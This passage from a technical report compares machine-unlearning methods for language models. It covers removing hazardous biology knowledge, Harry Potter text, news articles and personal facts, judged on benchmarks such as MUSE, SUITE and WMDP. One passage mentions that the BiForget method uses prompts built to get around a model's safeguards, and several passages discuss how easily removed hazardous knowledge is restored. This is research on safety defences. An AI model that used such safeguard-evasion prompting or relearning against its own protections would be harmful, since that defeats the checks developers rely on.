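- If the document clearly belongs to the field, the whole network processes it, but only the reserved part learns from it.
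- If the document clearly belongs elsewhere, the network processes it with the reserved part switched off, so the rest learns to manage alone.
- If the label is uncertain, training proceeds as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

This method improves on filtering when the classifier misses documents. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, unlabelled text from the field mostly changes that part anyway. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the field to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model's remaining knowledge of Spanish matched what an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text,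 the model would have learned from all of it. The percentage was lower in larger models, but even the largest model tested was very small.

Shilov and colleagues then used masking to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, the model predicted biology text less well than models trained on filtered data. Masking required about 5% more computation. Restoring the model's normal performance on biology took 350 training steps on 92 million tokens of biology. After RMU, the same model needed 50 steps and 13 million tokens. The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so recovery took about two thirds of that amount after masking and less than a tenth after RMU. A model that had never seen articles labelled as biology needed 325 steps, so masking was about as durable as filtering.

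The models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so the experiment shows only that they became worse at predicting biology text. Biology also made up almost 4% of the training tokens, probably a much larger share than hazardous material makes up in web text. Shilov and colleagues expect that their method, like filtering, would do little to stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

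Filtering, masking and GRAM all require the developer to choose the field before training. GRAM, a 2026 method from Roland and colleagues, also builds a network from separate modules to control access to particular capabilities. Jin and colleagues tried to separate a field in models that had already learned it. Their method, REX, relies on *mixture of experts*, a common design in which each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

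REX first finds the experts that the model uses much more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. It adds copies of them to the model and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text updates no experts except the copies, while ordinary text updates only the original experts and cannot be routed to the copies. The router learns to send hazardous text to the copies and ordinary text to the original experts. The original experts no longer train on hazardous text, so their hazardous knowledge fades. The developer then deletes the copies and uses a little RMU to remove the hazardous knowledge that remains. Authorised users can have the version with the copies, and the public gets the version without them.

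In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the extra experts lowered the biology score by 48.4 points and changed MMLU by less than three. Jin and colleagues then gave REX the same 250 million tokens of fine-tuning that had returned the RMU model to 78.3%. REX's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%.

The comparison favours REX in one respect. Jin and colleagues' procedure restores the extra experts during fine-tuning, so they can absorb any hazardous knowledge that returns, and the developer deletes them again before release. The result therefore shows that a developer can keep training a model without undoing the removal. It does not show how well the public version, which lacks those experts, resists retraining by someone who downloads it, which is what a developer of open models most needs to know.

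## Does deleting the text delete the knowledge?

The company would save a lot of work if one operation could satisfy more than one request. If deleting the newspaper's article also removed what the model knows about Morvand, the company wouldn't need a separate method for removing knowledge about people. If stopping the model from answering questions about virology also removed every trace of the papers it learned from, the safety staff's work would satisfy the publishers of those papers too.

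The Harry Potter novels are a good test of this because researchers have treated them as text, as an entity and as a domain. A publisher can supply the text to be deleted, but fan sites, reviews and encyclopaedias describe the same characters and events in different words, so those pages wouldn't count as copies.

### An early attempt to erase Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) had a record-level goal, to make Llama-2-7B behave roughly as if Meta had trained it on everything except the Harry Potter books. Their method took about one hour of processor time, compared with more than 184,000 hours for the original training.

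Eldan and Russinovich decided against gradient ascent, which would have penalised the model for predicting the books' text. If a character says "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", the penalty mostly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves. If the text names Ron as Harry's best friend, making "Ron" less likely may only make "Hermione" the most likely answer. They wanted instead to replace each such word with the one that a model not trained on the books would have predicted. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions from two sources.

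The first source was a disguised version of the books. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 names and expressions specific to them and gave each an ordinary substitute, so that "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". The original model then predicted each next token from the disguised text. The second source was a copy of the model that they trained further on the books, until it tended to continue even neutral sentences with Harry Potter material. If a token scored higher in this copy than in the original, the books were probably the reason.

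Let $v_{\text{disguised}}$ be the original model's scores for every possible next token in the disguised text, and $v_{\text{reinforced}}$ the further-trained copy's scores in the real text. The estimate is

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{disguised}} - \alpha \max(0,\ v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{disguised}}),$$

with $\alpha = 5$. Suppose that after "Harry Potter studies", the word "magic" scores 2 in the disguised text and 6 in the copy. Its new score is $2 - 5 \times 4 = -18$. If "art" scores 3 and 1, it stays at 3 and wins. Eldan and Russinovich then trained the original model, on the undisguised text, to predict the winning token at each position.

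The model's score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. None of its scores on seven general benchmarks fell by more than 2.6 percentage points. According to the paper's summary, the altered model could effectively no longer produce or recall anything about Harry Potter.

This claim is much broader than the goal. When asked for famous fictional schools, the altered model still named Hogwarts, and it still identified "Mudblood" as an insult. Eldan and Russinovich called such answers leaks. They noted that none revealed more than Wikipedia would, and suspected that their forget set had covered too little of the Harry Potter world outside the books. But a model retrained without the novels would still have been trained on other text about them and would probably name Hogwarts too, so the answer is correct by the paper's goal. Elsewhere in the paper, Eldan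 and Russinovich even describe forgetting the Wikipedia article on the books as an unwanted side effect. The forget set itself combined 2.1 million tokens from the novels with a million from synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopaedia-style entries about them.

The model that was meant to forget Harry Potter was released by its developers, who invited others to look for remnants. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, ran it on a home computer and found two explicit mentions of Harry Potter in ten answers, and two near misses, one of them a villain called "Voldemar Grunther". He also asked twice, in almost identical words, what a muggle was. The first answer referred him to "the harry harris series by jasper fforde". The second gave the right meaning and the right series, but named Terry Pratchett as the author. A test that asks each question only once could easily miss such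 remnants. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that after an attempt to unlearn Harry Potter, questions in Russian still produced correct descriptions of Harry, Dumbledore and Snape.

Shostack's ten prompts are enough to refute the broad claim. They give little evidence about whether the original goal was met, since many people who have never read the novels can define "muggle". Testing that goal requires comparison with a model that never trained on the books.

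### Measuring text and knowledge separately

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made such a comparison possible. The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model whose original training data did not include the Harry Potter books. They trained one copy on the books and on articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki, which gave them a model that had the books to forget. They trained a second copy, the retrained reference, on the wiki articles alone. They did the same with BBC news articles, which they split at random into a forget set and a retain set. For these, they started with a model that Meta had released before the articles appeared.

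They then measured three things that a request to "remove the books" might mean.

To measure *verbatim memorisation*, the tester gives the model $f$ the first $l$ tokens of a passage $x$ and compares its continuation with the real one:

$$\text{VerbMem} = \text{average of } \text{ROUGE}\big(f(x_{\le l}),\ x_{>l}\big).$$

ROUGE measures how many words two texts share in the same order, from 0 to 100. *Knowledge memorisation* uses the same score on questions $q$ about the text, with answers $a$ that GPT-4 took from it:

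$$\text{KnowMem} = \text{average of } \text{ROUGE}\big(f(q),\ a\big).$$

*Privacy leakage* relies on membership inference. Let AUC be the probability that a passage from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a passage it has never seen. At 0.5, the test cannot tell them apart. The measure compares the unlearned model with the retrained one:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

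A value near zero is good. A large negative value means the forget set still looks familiar, and a large positive value means it looks unusually unfamiliar, which also makes it identifiable.

The table shows some of the results. The last column is the score on questions about the retain set, which should stay high.

| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
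| **Books:** before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5% | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0% | 74.5 |
| First part of Eldan and Russinovich's method | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5% | 63.6 |
| NPO with a penalty for drift | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5% | 44.6 |
| **News:** before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
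| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |

Retraining without the books is perfect record deletion. It removed almost all of the model's ability to recite them, but the knowledge score fell by only about half, from 59.4 to 28.9. Results for the news articles were similar.

Some of the remaining knowledge must come from other texts. The fan wiki retells much of the plot, and the starting model's training data may have included ordinary web pages about Harry Potter. In the news test, a retained article may report the same event as a deleted one. The model may also infer an answer from other facts it retains.

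Guessing and the scoring method also account for some of it. One of the news questions asks who will moderate an online event with the politician Ron DeSantis, and the expected answer is "tech entrepreneur David Sacks". The guess "tech entrepreneur Elon Musk" would match two of the four words and score 50 despite being wrong. The verbatim score has the same weakness, because any two English passages share some words in the same order. The retrained model's 14.3 may therefore involve no memory of the novels, and its 28.9 does not mean it knows 29% of the answers. We cannot tell from Lee and colleagues' scores how much each source contributes. A score from the starting model, before any training on the wiki, would help to separate them.

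Compared with retraining, the unlearning methods leave a wider gap between how much text a model loses and how much knowledge it loses. On the news articles, NPO with training on the retain set reduced recitation to almost nothing, far below the retrained model's level, while the knowledge score only fell from 63.9 to 54.6. The first part of Eldan and Russinovich's method, which uses the further-trained copy but not the disguised text, brought recitation of the books close to the retrained level and left nearly all the knowledge in place. This does not fairly test the full method, since Eldan and Russinovich had found that this part did little without the other. Lee and colleagues also report an earlier comparison by Lynch and others, who found that familiarity with the forgotten material fell after unlearning but stayed above that of a retrained model.

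Newer methods still remove a text with less damage to the model than they remove the knowledge in it. In November 2026, Shkabrii and colleagues compared their method, PINT, with six others on the same news articles, trying many settings of each. PINT reduced word-for-word reproduction to the retrained model's level while keeping 91% of the original model's utility, measured here by its score on questions about other articles. Gradient ascent kept 83% and RMU 68%. Every method, including PINT, lost at least a third of its utility before it answered questions about the forgotten articles as poorly as the retrained model does.

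PINT's design may explain part of the difference. It works on the articles' raw text, and Shkabrii and colleagues prove a bound on how many tokens of that text the model can still predict. The bound does not cover questions that express the same fact in different words.

### Reciting text after its deletion

So far, deleting a record has at least removed its text, but even this depends on what counts as a copy. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tests the usual definition, which counts a passage as part of the training data if the two share at least one *n-gram*, a run of $n$ consecutive tokens.

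They trained language models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document. If the model produced the next 25 exactly, they put the 50-token sequence on a list. They deleted every occurrence of the listed sequences from the training data, trained new models from scratch, and repeated the test.

When they deleted only exact matches of all 50 tokens, the new models still completed about 40% of the sequences word for word. Many of these had near-duplicates in the data or shared shorter runs of tokens with other documents. Others were predictable, such as a sequence that counts upwards. Stricter filters, which also deleted passages with shorter matches, reduced the share to about 1%.

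If a website alters a single token in a 50-token passage, no 50-token match remains, and the exact filter keeps the altered copy. A filter with $n = 25$ would still catch it, because the other 49 tokens fall into two runs, at least one of which has 25 or more tokens.

The 40% figure probably overstates the problem for a newspaper article. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment for *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), many of the sequences their model memorised were software licences and other boilerplate, which exists in many slightly different versions. An original article has fewer variants, though news agencies and aggregators produce some.

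Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit the definition deliberately. They built training sets that contained no n-gram of a chosen text and still taught a model to recite it, in one case by training on many overlapping fragments, each shorter than $n$. This worked for all six texts they tried. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a text shares no n-gram with the training data even though the model recites it.

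A smaller $n$ makes such tricks harder, but it also matches more unrelated text, and Liu and colleagues doubt that any single value works. They argue that a sound definition would have to consider how the developer prepared the data as well as what the data contain, because nobody could have cut the chosen text into fragments without having all of it.

This weakens the main advantage of the record-level view, its exact standard. Someone has to choose $n$ before it is clear which records to leave out of the retrained reference. The company would build different reference models with $n = 50$ and $n = 25$, and one might reproduce a passage that the other cannot.

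### Finding the passages behind a request

Liu and colleagues at least knew which sequences to look for in their experiment. A songwriter who wants a model to stop reproducing a song usually knows the lyrics but not which documents the model learned them from. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies how to turn such a request into a forget set. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, has 50 books and 4,616 songs from the American charts.

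They first measured how far these works have spread. In one collection of training text, exact matches of at least five words cover 94% of the lyrics of *Never Gonna Give You Up*, and matches of at least 25 words cover 56%. The matches come from at least 147 documents. Across the collections they searched, they found the lyrics in places including a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a restaurant review, which no one looking for copies of the song would think to delete.

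Text in a work can also appear in sources older than the work. About a fifth of *Red Terror*, a song by The Weeknd, matches text in a collection that predates the song, because the lyrics quote a poem from 1910. Another of his songs, *Drive*, came out after two of the tested models, so there is no record of the song to delete, yet both models gave high probability to parts of its repetitive chorus.

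To measure reproduction, Jha and colleagues cut each work into overlapping windows of 200 characters. The model reads the first half, $x$, and they calculate the probability that it continues with the second half, $z$:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=1}^{|z|} p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}).$$

A window is *extractable* if $p_z$ is at least 0.001, which means that a thousand sampled continuations would include the real one at least once on average. Each request normally covered 50 works. A good result would make the windows of those works unextractable without affecting the windows of any other works.

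They compared four ways of choosing the forget set. Two used BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, each on a different collection. The third searched for the longest exact matches. The fourth, more a check on the experiment than a practical method, used the requested works' own text, including the windows on which the test would run.

The models were then trained on each forget set with three unlearning algorithms, SimNPO, UNDIAL and RMU. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference. UNDIAL trains the model to match its own earlier predictions, with the forgotten tokens made less likely. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage reduction in extractable windows from the requested works, and the second is the reduction for other works, which should be zero. The figures are averages over three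 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Source of the forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, general training text | 10.5 / 18.7 | 98.2 / 83.5 | 32.8 / 35.5 |
| Keyword search, later training mix | 6.8 / 20.1 | 92.9 / 86.5 | 37.4 / 48.2 |
| Exact-match search, later training mix | 7.9 / 20.6 | 84.5 / 79.0 | 34.8 / 44.3 |
| The requested text itself | 100.0 / 84.9 | 100.0 / 84.1 | 67.5 / 66.1 |

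A developer who used SimNPO would conclude that searching for passages hardly works, but UNDIAL suppressed nearly all of the requested text using the same passages. A developer therefore cannot judge the forget set and the algorithm separately.

Whenever an algorithm suppressed most of the requested text, it also suppressed at least about two thirds of the extractable text from works outside the request. Using the exact lyrics did not prevent this. Jha and colleagues suggest that the extractable passages of different works are linked, partly because the works draw on the same phrases and documents.

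Two features of the experiment complicate the comparison between rows. The forget sets differ in size: for Llama-3.1-8B, the first search produced 2,901 windows and the requested text produced 8,513, so the algorithms also trained for longer on the second. The searched collections also belong to the open OLMo project, so they are only a proxy for the training data of models from other developers.

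CleanSlate also uses questions to test whether the models retain facts about the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep (the cupboard under the stairs). When UNDIAL was applied to the requested text itself, the models lost every extractable window of the requested works, but their accuracy on these questions fell by only 2.6 percentage points, from about 29%. The questions also cover other works, and Jha and colleagues kept only those that at least one of two separate models could answer, so the test favours widely known facts. This still agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that a model can stop reciting a book and retain knowledge of what happens in it.

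Jha and colleagues consider this a success because they hold that a request to stop reproducing a song should not affect the model's knowledge of the song. The newspaper might accept the same outcome if its only concern is copying, but for Morvand it would be a failure.

### Removing the answers but not the trace

Lee and colleagues' results show that a model can lose its knowledge of a subject and still carry traces of the records it learned from, so a request to forget a person or a field doesn't necessarily cover the smaller request to forget those records. With a penalty for drift, NPO made the Books model slightly worse than the retrained one at answering questions about the Harry Potter novels, and it could hardly recite them. But its privacy leakage was still −43.5%, compared with −57.5% before unlearning, so about three quarters of the measured trace remained. Plain gradient ascent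 ruined the model, which scored zero on every question, about the books or anything else, yet its leakage was still −25%.

On the news articles, gradient difference made the opposite error. It reduced knowledge of the articles to about the retrained model's level, but made them look far too unfamiliar. The retrained model's AUC was 0.47, so a leakage of 108.1% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. Given a forgotten article and an unseen one, an observer could identify the forgotten article about 98% of the time by choosing the one to which the model assigned the lower probability.

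These figures date from 2024, and at least one later method does much better. *GROM* (2026), which needs no repeated training, reports a leakage of −3.8% on the news articles, close to the retrained model's zero. However, *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the membership test behind this measure can give quite different results depending on which passages the tester samples. Most methods also failed the planted-noise test of Pawelczyk and colleagues, which avoids that problem.

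A developer can also suppress answers without changing the model. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) gives examples in which Llama-2-7B-chat, with only a guardrail around it, denies all knowledge of Harry Potter. Asked about the device that lets Hermione travel back in time, it replies that it has never heard of such a thing. The model's parameters are unchanged, so they still hold whatever trace the books left, though a user who sees only these replies might conclude that the model has forgotten them.

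The trace can matter even when the model reveals nothing else. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose records helped train a diagnostic model for a particular disease. Even if the hospital makes the model refuse every question about the patient, a membership test may still show that the records were in the training data, and therefore that the patient has the disease.

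## Why methods that succeed at one level fail at another

RMU lowers a model's score on hazardous biology almost to chance, so the company's safety staff might reasonably choose it. If the company then used RMU to remove only Morvand's phone number, the model might also forget where she works.

A method may fail at another level because it changes the model in a way that suits only one kind of target. It may also fail because researchers gave it the wrong text for that level or tested it with the wrong questions. If the method is the problem, the company needs another algorithm, but if the data are the problem, it can keep the algorithm and revise the forget set and the retain set.

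### How RMU makes different facts alike

RMU pushes the model's activations on every piece of forget text towards one point, $c\,\mathbf{u}$. Shkabrii and colleagues show what this involves by splitting the loss in two. Let $z_1, \dots, z_m$ be the activations at the $m$ token positions in the forget text, each a list of $d$ numbers, and let $\bar z$ be their average. The gap between an activation and the target is its gap from the average plus the average's gap from the target:

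$$z_j - c\,\mathbf{u} = (z_j - \bar z) + (\bar z - c\,\mathbf{u}).$$

Squaring both sides and adding up over all positions produces a cross term, but this is zero because deviations from an average always sum to zero. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{md}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \|z_j - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2 = \frac{1}{d}\|\bar z - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2 + \frac{1}{md}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|z_j - \bar z\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is the distance of the average activation from the target, and the second is the spread of the activations around their average. Suppose there are only two activations, the single numbers 8 and 12, and the target is 10. The average is already on target, but the loss is still 4 because of the spread, and it reaches zero only if both activations become 10. A low RMU loss therefore requires all the forget activations to be nearly identical, whatever the text was about.

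This does little harm when the target is virology, since the safety staff want the model to answer every expert question equally badly, including questions nobody listed. It is a problem when the target is one fact about a person. The activations on a sentence about Morvand's phone number also carry information about who she is. Erasing that information also lowers RMU's forget loss, and only the retain loss discourages this.

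Shkabrii and colleagues built a benchmark called bioS to measure the effect. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions about 1,024 fictitious people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. Every combination occurred 16 times, so neither could be inferred from the other. The task was to make the model forget the occupations of 256 people but keep their majors. For example, it should forget that Isabelle Naomi Ashton is a manager but remember that she studied physics. The test questions used wordings that had not appeared in training. Each had eight possible answers, so guessing would score 12.5%.

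RMU and PINT both reduced accuracy on the occupations to about the level of guessing. But RMU also reduced accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%. RMU still did worse than PINT with other layers and settings.

The small retain set in this experiment contained the majors of 128 of the 256 people and of 128 other people. If RMU had preserved only the majors in its retain set, it would still have scored at least 50%. It must therefore have lost most of the facts it was trained to keep, and adding more people to the retain set might not have helped much. By the same arithmetic, PINT kept at least 94% of the majors missing from its retain set.

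### Forgetting a fact without collapsing the rest

PINT aims to make the *prefix representation*, the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the next token, statistically independent of that token in the forget text. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC:

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{m^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH).$$

$K$ is a table that compares every pair of positions. Its entry is 1 when the two representations are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The entry in $L$ is 1 when the same token follows both positions, and 0 otherwise. $H$ subtracts averages, and $\text{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of the resulting table. The value is high when positions that precede the same token have unusually similar representations, which the model can then use to predict the token.

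Suppose the forget text has four positions, two before "florist" and two before "doctor", and representations can lie at two distant points, A and B. If both florist representations are at A and both doctor representations are at B, HSIC is 0.25. If each point has one of each, HSIC is 0, because the occupation can't be inferred from the location. HSIC is also 0 if all four representations are at A. RMU permits only this last arrangement. PINT also permits the one with a florist and a doctor at each point, where the representations still differ and can carry other information, such as the person's major.

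Shkabrii and colleagues prove that the relation runs in one direction. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}$ is RMU's forget loss, computed at the final layer, then

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} \le L_k^2\, d\, \hat p_{\max}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}},$$

where $\hat p_{\max}$ is the share of the most common token and $L_k$ depends on how $K$ measures closeness. A small RMU loss guarantees a small HSIC, but HSIC can be small while the RMU loss is large.

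They also connect HSIC to what the model can recite. *Exact memorisation*, EM, is the share of positions in the forget text at which the model predicts the next token correctly. Some of these predictions need no memory of the text, because words such as "was" and "a" are so common. Let $\text{EM}_\perp$ be the score the same predictions would get against tokens drawn at random from the forget text, about 0.01 on TOFU. Then

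$$\text{EM} - \text{EM}_\perp \le C_\theta \sqrt{\text{HSIC}}.$$

The factor $C_\theta$ is small when similar representations lead to the same prediction. It depends on the model, so unlearning could in principle raise it enough to cancel the fall in HSIC. Shkabrii and colleagues did not find this at any checkpoint they measured.

A comparison of PINT with six other methods covered eight benchmark settings and about 2,400 combinations of training settings in total. Each method's score was the area under a curve showing the best utility it could reach at each level of forgetting. A score of 1 means that the method reached the forgetting target without losing any utility. PINT averaged 0.95, and no other method averaged more than 0.90. PINT was best or within 1% of the best on six of the eight benchmark settings.

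That lead is modest compared with the difference of 78 percentage points on bioS. The bioS figures cover only RMU and PINT, so they don't show how gradient difference or NPO would do there. But they suggest that the choice of method matters most when the model has to forget some facts about a person and keep others, which most of the other benchmarks don't require.

### Whole classes and scattered examples

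Earlier research on image classifiers found a similar pattern. Making a classifier forget a whole class, such as every photograph of a cat, is usually easier than making it forget the same number of randomly chosen photographs.

Much of the difference comes from how a model retrained without the removed data would behave. A classifier retrained without any cats never answers "cat", so the unlearning method only has to suppress one output. If a random tenth of the training set is removed instead, a retrained classifier that labels 95% of new photographs correctly would also label about 95% of the removed ones correctly, because it learned what cats look like from the others. The unlearning method then has to change the model's behaviour on the few removed photographs that it had memorised and leave the rest alone. Similar photographs in the retain set also push the model back towards its original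 answers.

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026) summarises a more general account by Zhao and others, in which forget sets are harder to remove when the model has memorised them more strongly or when they are more entangled with the retain set. A whole class is often less entangled than a random sample, but this depends on the labels. If a classifier has a single label for all dogs, removing every husky doesn't remove a class, since a classifier retrained without them would still label most huskies as dogs.

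The analogy helps to explain RMU's results. Expert virology is fairly separate from a model's other knowledge, so a crude method can remove it with tolerable damage to the rest. But a question about Ashton's occupation differs from one about her major only in the attribute it concerns. The analogy is imperfect, because a language model has no single output for virology that a method could switch off, and the boundary between virology and general biology is much less clear than the one between cats and dogs.

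### The same methods with better questions

The strongest evidence that the data cause these failures comes from *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, SUITE, covers four topics that models already know from ordinary training: the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic consists of 25 facts, so in this report's terms, the task is to forget a group of listed facts. For Jobs and Spears, the model has to forget sensitive details without forgetting the person.

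Peleg and colleagues write three kinds of question about each fact:

- A *direct* question names the topic, such as how many seconds after liftoff the *Challenger* broke apart.
- A *reverse* question gives the fact and asks for the topic, such as which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
- An *indirect* question leaves out the name and requires a further step of reasoning, such as how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred.

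Each question has 15 variants: ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. One language model wrote the variants for training and another wrote those for testing, so that a method could not succeed by learning one model's style. The indirect questions appear only in the test. A fact counts as forgotten only if the tested model doesn't reveal it in answer to any of its questions.

The retain set is just as detailed, with 16 tiers at increasing distance from the topic. The five most distant tiers appear only in the test. The closest tier contains questions about the shuttle *Challenger* but not the disaster, such as what year it first flew. Later tiers cover the shuttle *Columbia*, then other accidents and space missions. Other questions share the form of a forget question (how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres) or one of its words (the depth of the Challenger Deep, the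 deepest known point in the ocean). The last group covers general knowledge.

To isolate the effect of the data, Peleg and colleagues also made a narrower training set from the same material, with only direct forget questions and a simpler retain set, following the design of an earlier benchmark. They trained models with six methods on each version and tested them all on the full set of questions. The table shows the results for the *Challenger* disaster on Llama-3.2-3B. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn trains the model to refuse, as does its successor JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues developed.

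| Method | Recoverable by direct questions, narrow training | Recoverable by any question, narrow training | Recoverable by any question, SUITE training | Retained knowledge, narrow → SUITE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92% | 100% | 100% | 51.1% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 16% | 4% | 23.8% → 45.2% |
| NPO | 16% | 96% | 12% | 40.8% → 39.8% |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 36% | 39.5% → 46.8% |
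| RMU | 4% | 100% | 100% | 46.9% → 49.8% |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 0% | 45.7% → 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 0% | 47.1% → 50.5% |

After narrow training, every method would have passed a test with only direct questions, yet NPO left 96% of the facts recoverable, mostly through reverse questions. Training with the same algorithm on SUITE's data cut this to 12%. Some of that drop is expected because the new data included reverse questions. But the share recoverable through direct or indirect questions also fell, from 28% to 12%, even though the model had never trained on an indirect question. More varied training questions evidently helped NPO's forgetting extend to question types that were not in the training data. They did not reduce the damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep, as NPO's score on that knowledge fell slightly.

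Better data had a larger effect on what gradient difference preserved. Its score on retained knowledge almost doubled, and it also forgot more. Under the narrow training, four of the six methods had lost every fact in the closest tier, which covered the shuttle itself. Nothing in the retain set had indicated that the model should remember the shuttle and forget only the disaster.

RMU is the exception. With SUITE's training data, direct questions recovered 8% of the facts, direct and indirect questions together recovered 68%, and reverse questions recovered 96%. Missing data cannot explain the 96%, because RMU had trained on reverse questions. Peleg and colleagues' tests of the narrowly trained model may help explain this. RMU disrupted the answer when a question contained "Challenger" with a capital letter, even if the question had nothing to do with the disaster, but not when the word was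 lowercase. Asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", the model repeated "Answer" over and over.

RMU may therefore have attached the disruption to the name instead of to the facts. A reverse or indirect question doesn't contain the name, so it wouldn't trigger the disruption. This would also fit the opposite failure on bioS, where every question contained the person's name and RMU removed the majors along with the occupations. Weak unlearning could also have contributed, since RMU kept almost all of the knowledge it was supposed to keep on SUITE. A stronger setting might have removed more of the target and done more damage.

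Even when a method removes the facts, the text a model generates in their place can matter more at one level than another. Peleg and colleagues removed the four topics one after another from the same Llama model. With gradient difference, 84% of the model's answers about those topics were gibberish, compared with 25% with NPO. Some methods led the model to generate new and damaging claims about Spears. Gibberish may be an acceptable answer to a question about virology, but an invented scandal could harm the person who asked to be forgotten.

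At moderate strength, PINT often replaces a forgotten fact with a plausible alternative, as a retrained model does. In one TOFU answer, an author's parents changed from a florist and a game developer to an actor and a professor of literature. This is harmless when the author is fictitious, but a real person may prefer that the model refuse to answer. JensUn++ trains the model to refuse even after it has begun to give the original answer, and it produced no gibberish in this test. It left 3% of the facts across the four topics recoverable.

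### Which text stands for a field

At the domain level, nobody can list the facts as Peleg and colleagues did, so the company has to choose a sample of text. To test how much this choice matters, Xu and colleagues compared WMDP's official forget text with four alternatives: a textbook written by GPT-4o-mini, a set built from keywords, a set built by filtering, and a set produced by their own method, BiForget. BiForget uses the model that will be unlearned to generate the forget set.

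For a domain, BiForget asks the model to list relevant concepts and then write about each one, stopping when new text no longer adds much variety. A second stage tries to reach knowledge that ordinary questions miss. It uses prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards and also has the model write question-answer pairs. It keeps the pairs to which the model assigns high probability, a sign that the model may have memorised the content.

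The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions after unlearning. A score of 25% is chance. The original model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 71.1% on these questions and 63.8% on MMLU. ELM and OBLIVIATE are two other unlearning methods.

| Forget set | RMU | ELM | OBLIVIATE | MMLU after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 28.4% | 32.2% | 32.1% | 59.1% |
| Textbook | 33.0% | 60.2% | 59.2% | 45.0% |
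| Keyword-built | 70.4% | 65.5% | 62.5% | 62.1% |
| Filtered | 55.8% | 68.8% | 61.6% | 49.4% |
| BiForget | 26.5% | 29.3% | 24.4% | 62.7% |

RMU brought performance close to chance with the official text but had almost no effect with the keyword-built set. The amount of text doesn't explain the difference, since the keyword-built set had 20,000 passages of 128 tokens and the official one had about 24,500, while BiForget's had only about 9,200.

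The official set has an unfair advantage because it contains the papers behind the test questions. But BiForget did at least as well without those papers, so overlap with the test is not necessary for a good result. Xu and colleagues argue that text a model writes itself matches its knowledge more closely than text from another model. The approach worked less well for cybersecurity, where RMU reached 28.6% with BiForget's text and 26.3% with the official text. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of the subject, which limited what it could write.

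Better text helped much less with the Harry Potter books. Xu and colleagues used NPO with a penalty for drift to compare unlearning on the novels themselves with unlearning on a BiForget set about half as long. On knowledge it should keep, the model scored 14.5 with the novels and 20.8 with BiForget, while a retrained model scores 74.5. The original results for the same benchmark, *MUSE*, include 44.6 for a method of the same kind. The strength of the unlearning and other training settings can evidently matter as much as the text, so it is hard to tell from a single run whether the algorithm or the data is at fault.

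### RMU's good results on TOFU

Xu and colleagues also used BiForget on TOFU. The model reworded each question-answer pair in the forget set, for instance by changing its style or point of view, and the unlearning method used the original and reworded pairs together for training. The table shows forget quality, the p-value of TOFU's comparison with the retrained reference. Each cell gives the score with the original pairs alone, then with the reworded pairs added.

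| Method | 2 authors removed | 10 authors removed | 20 authors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.00 → 0.06 |
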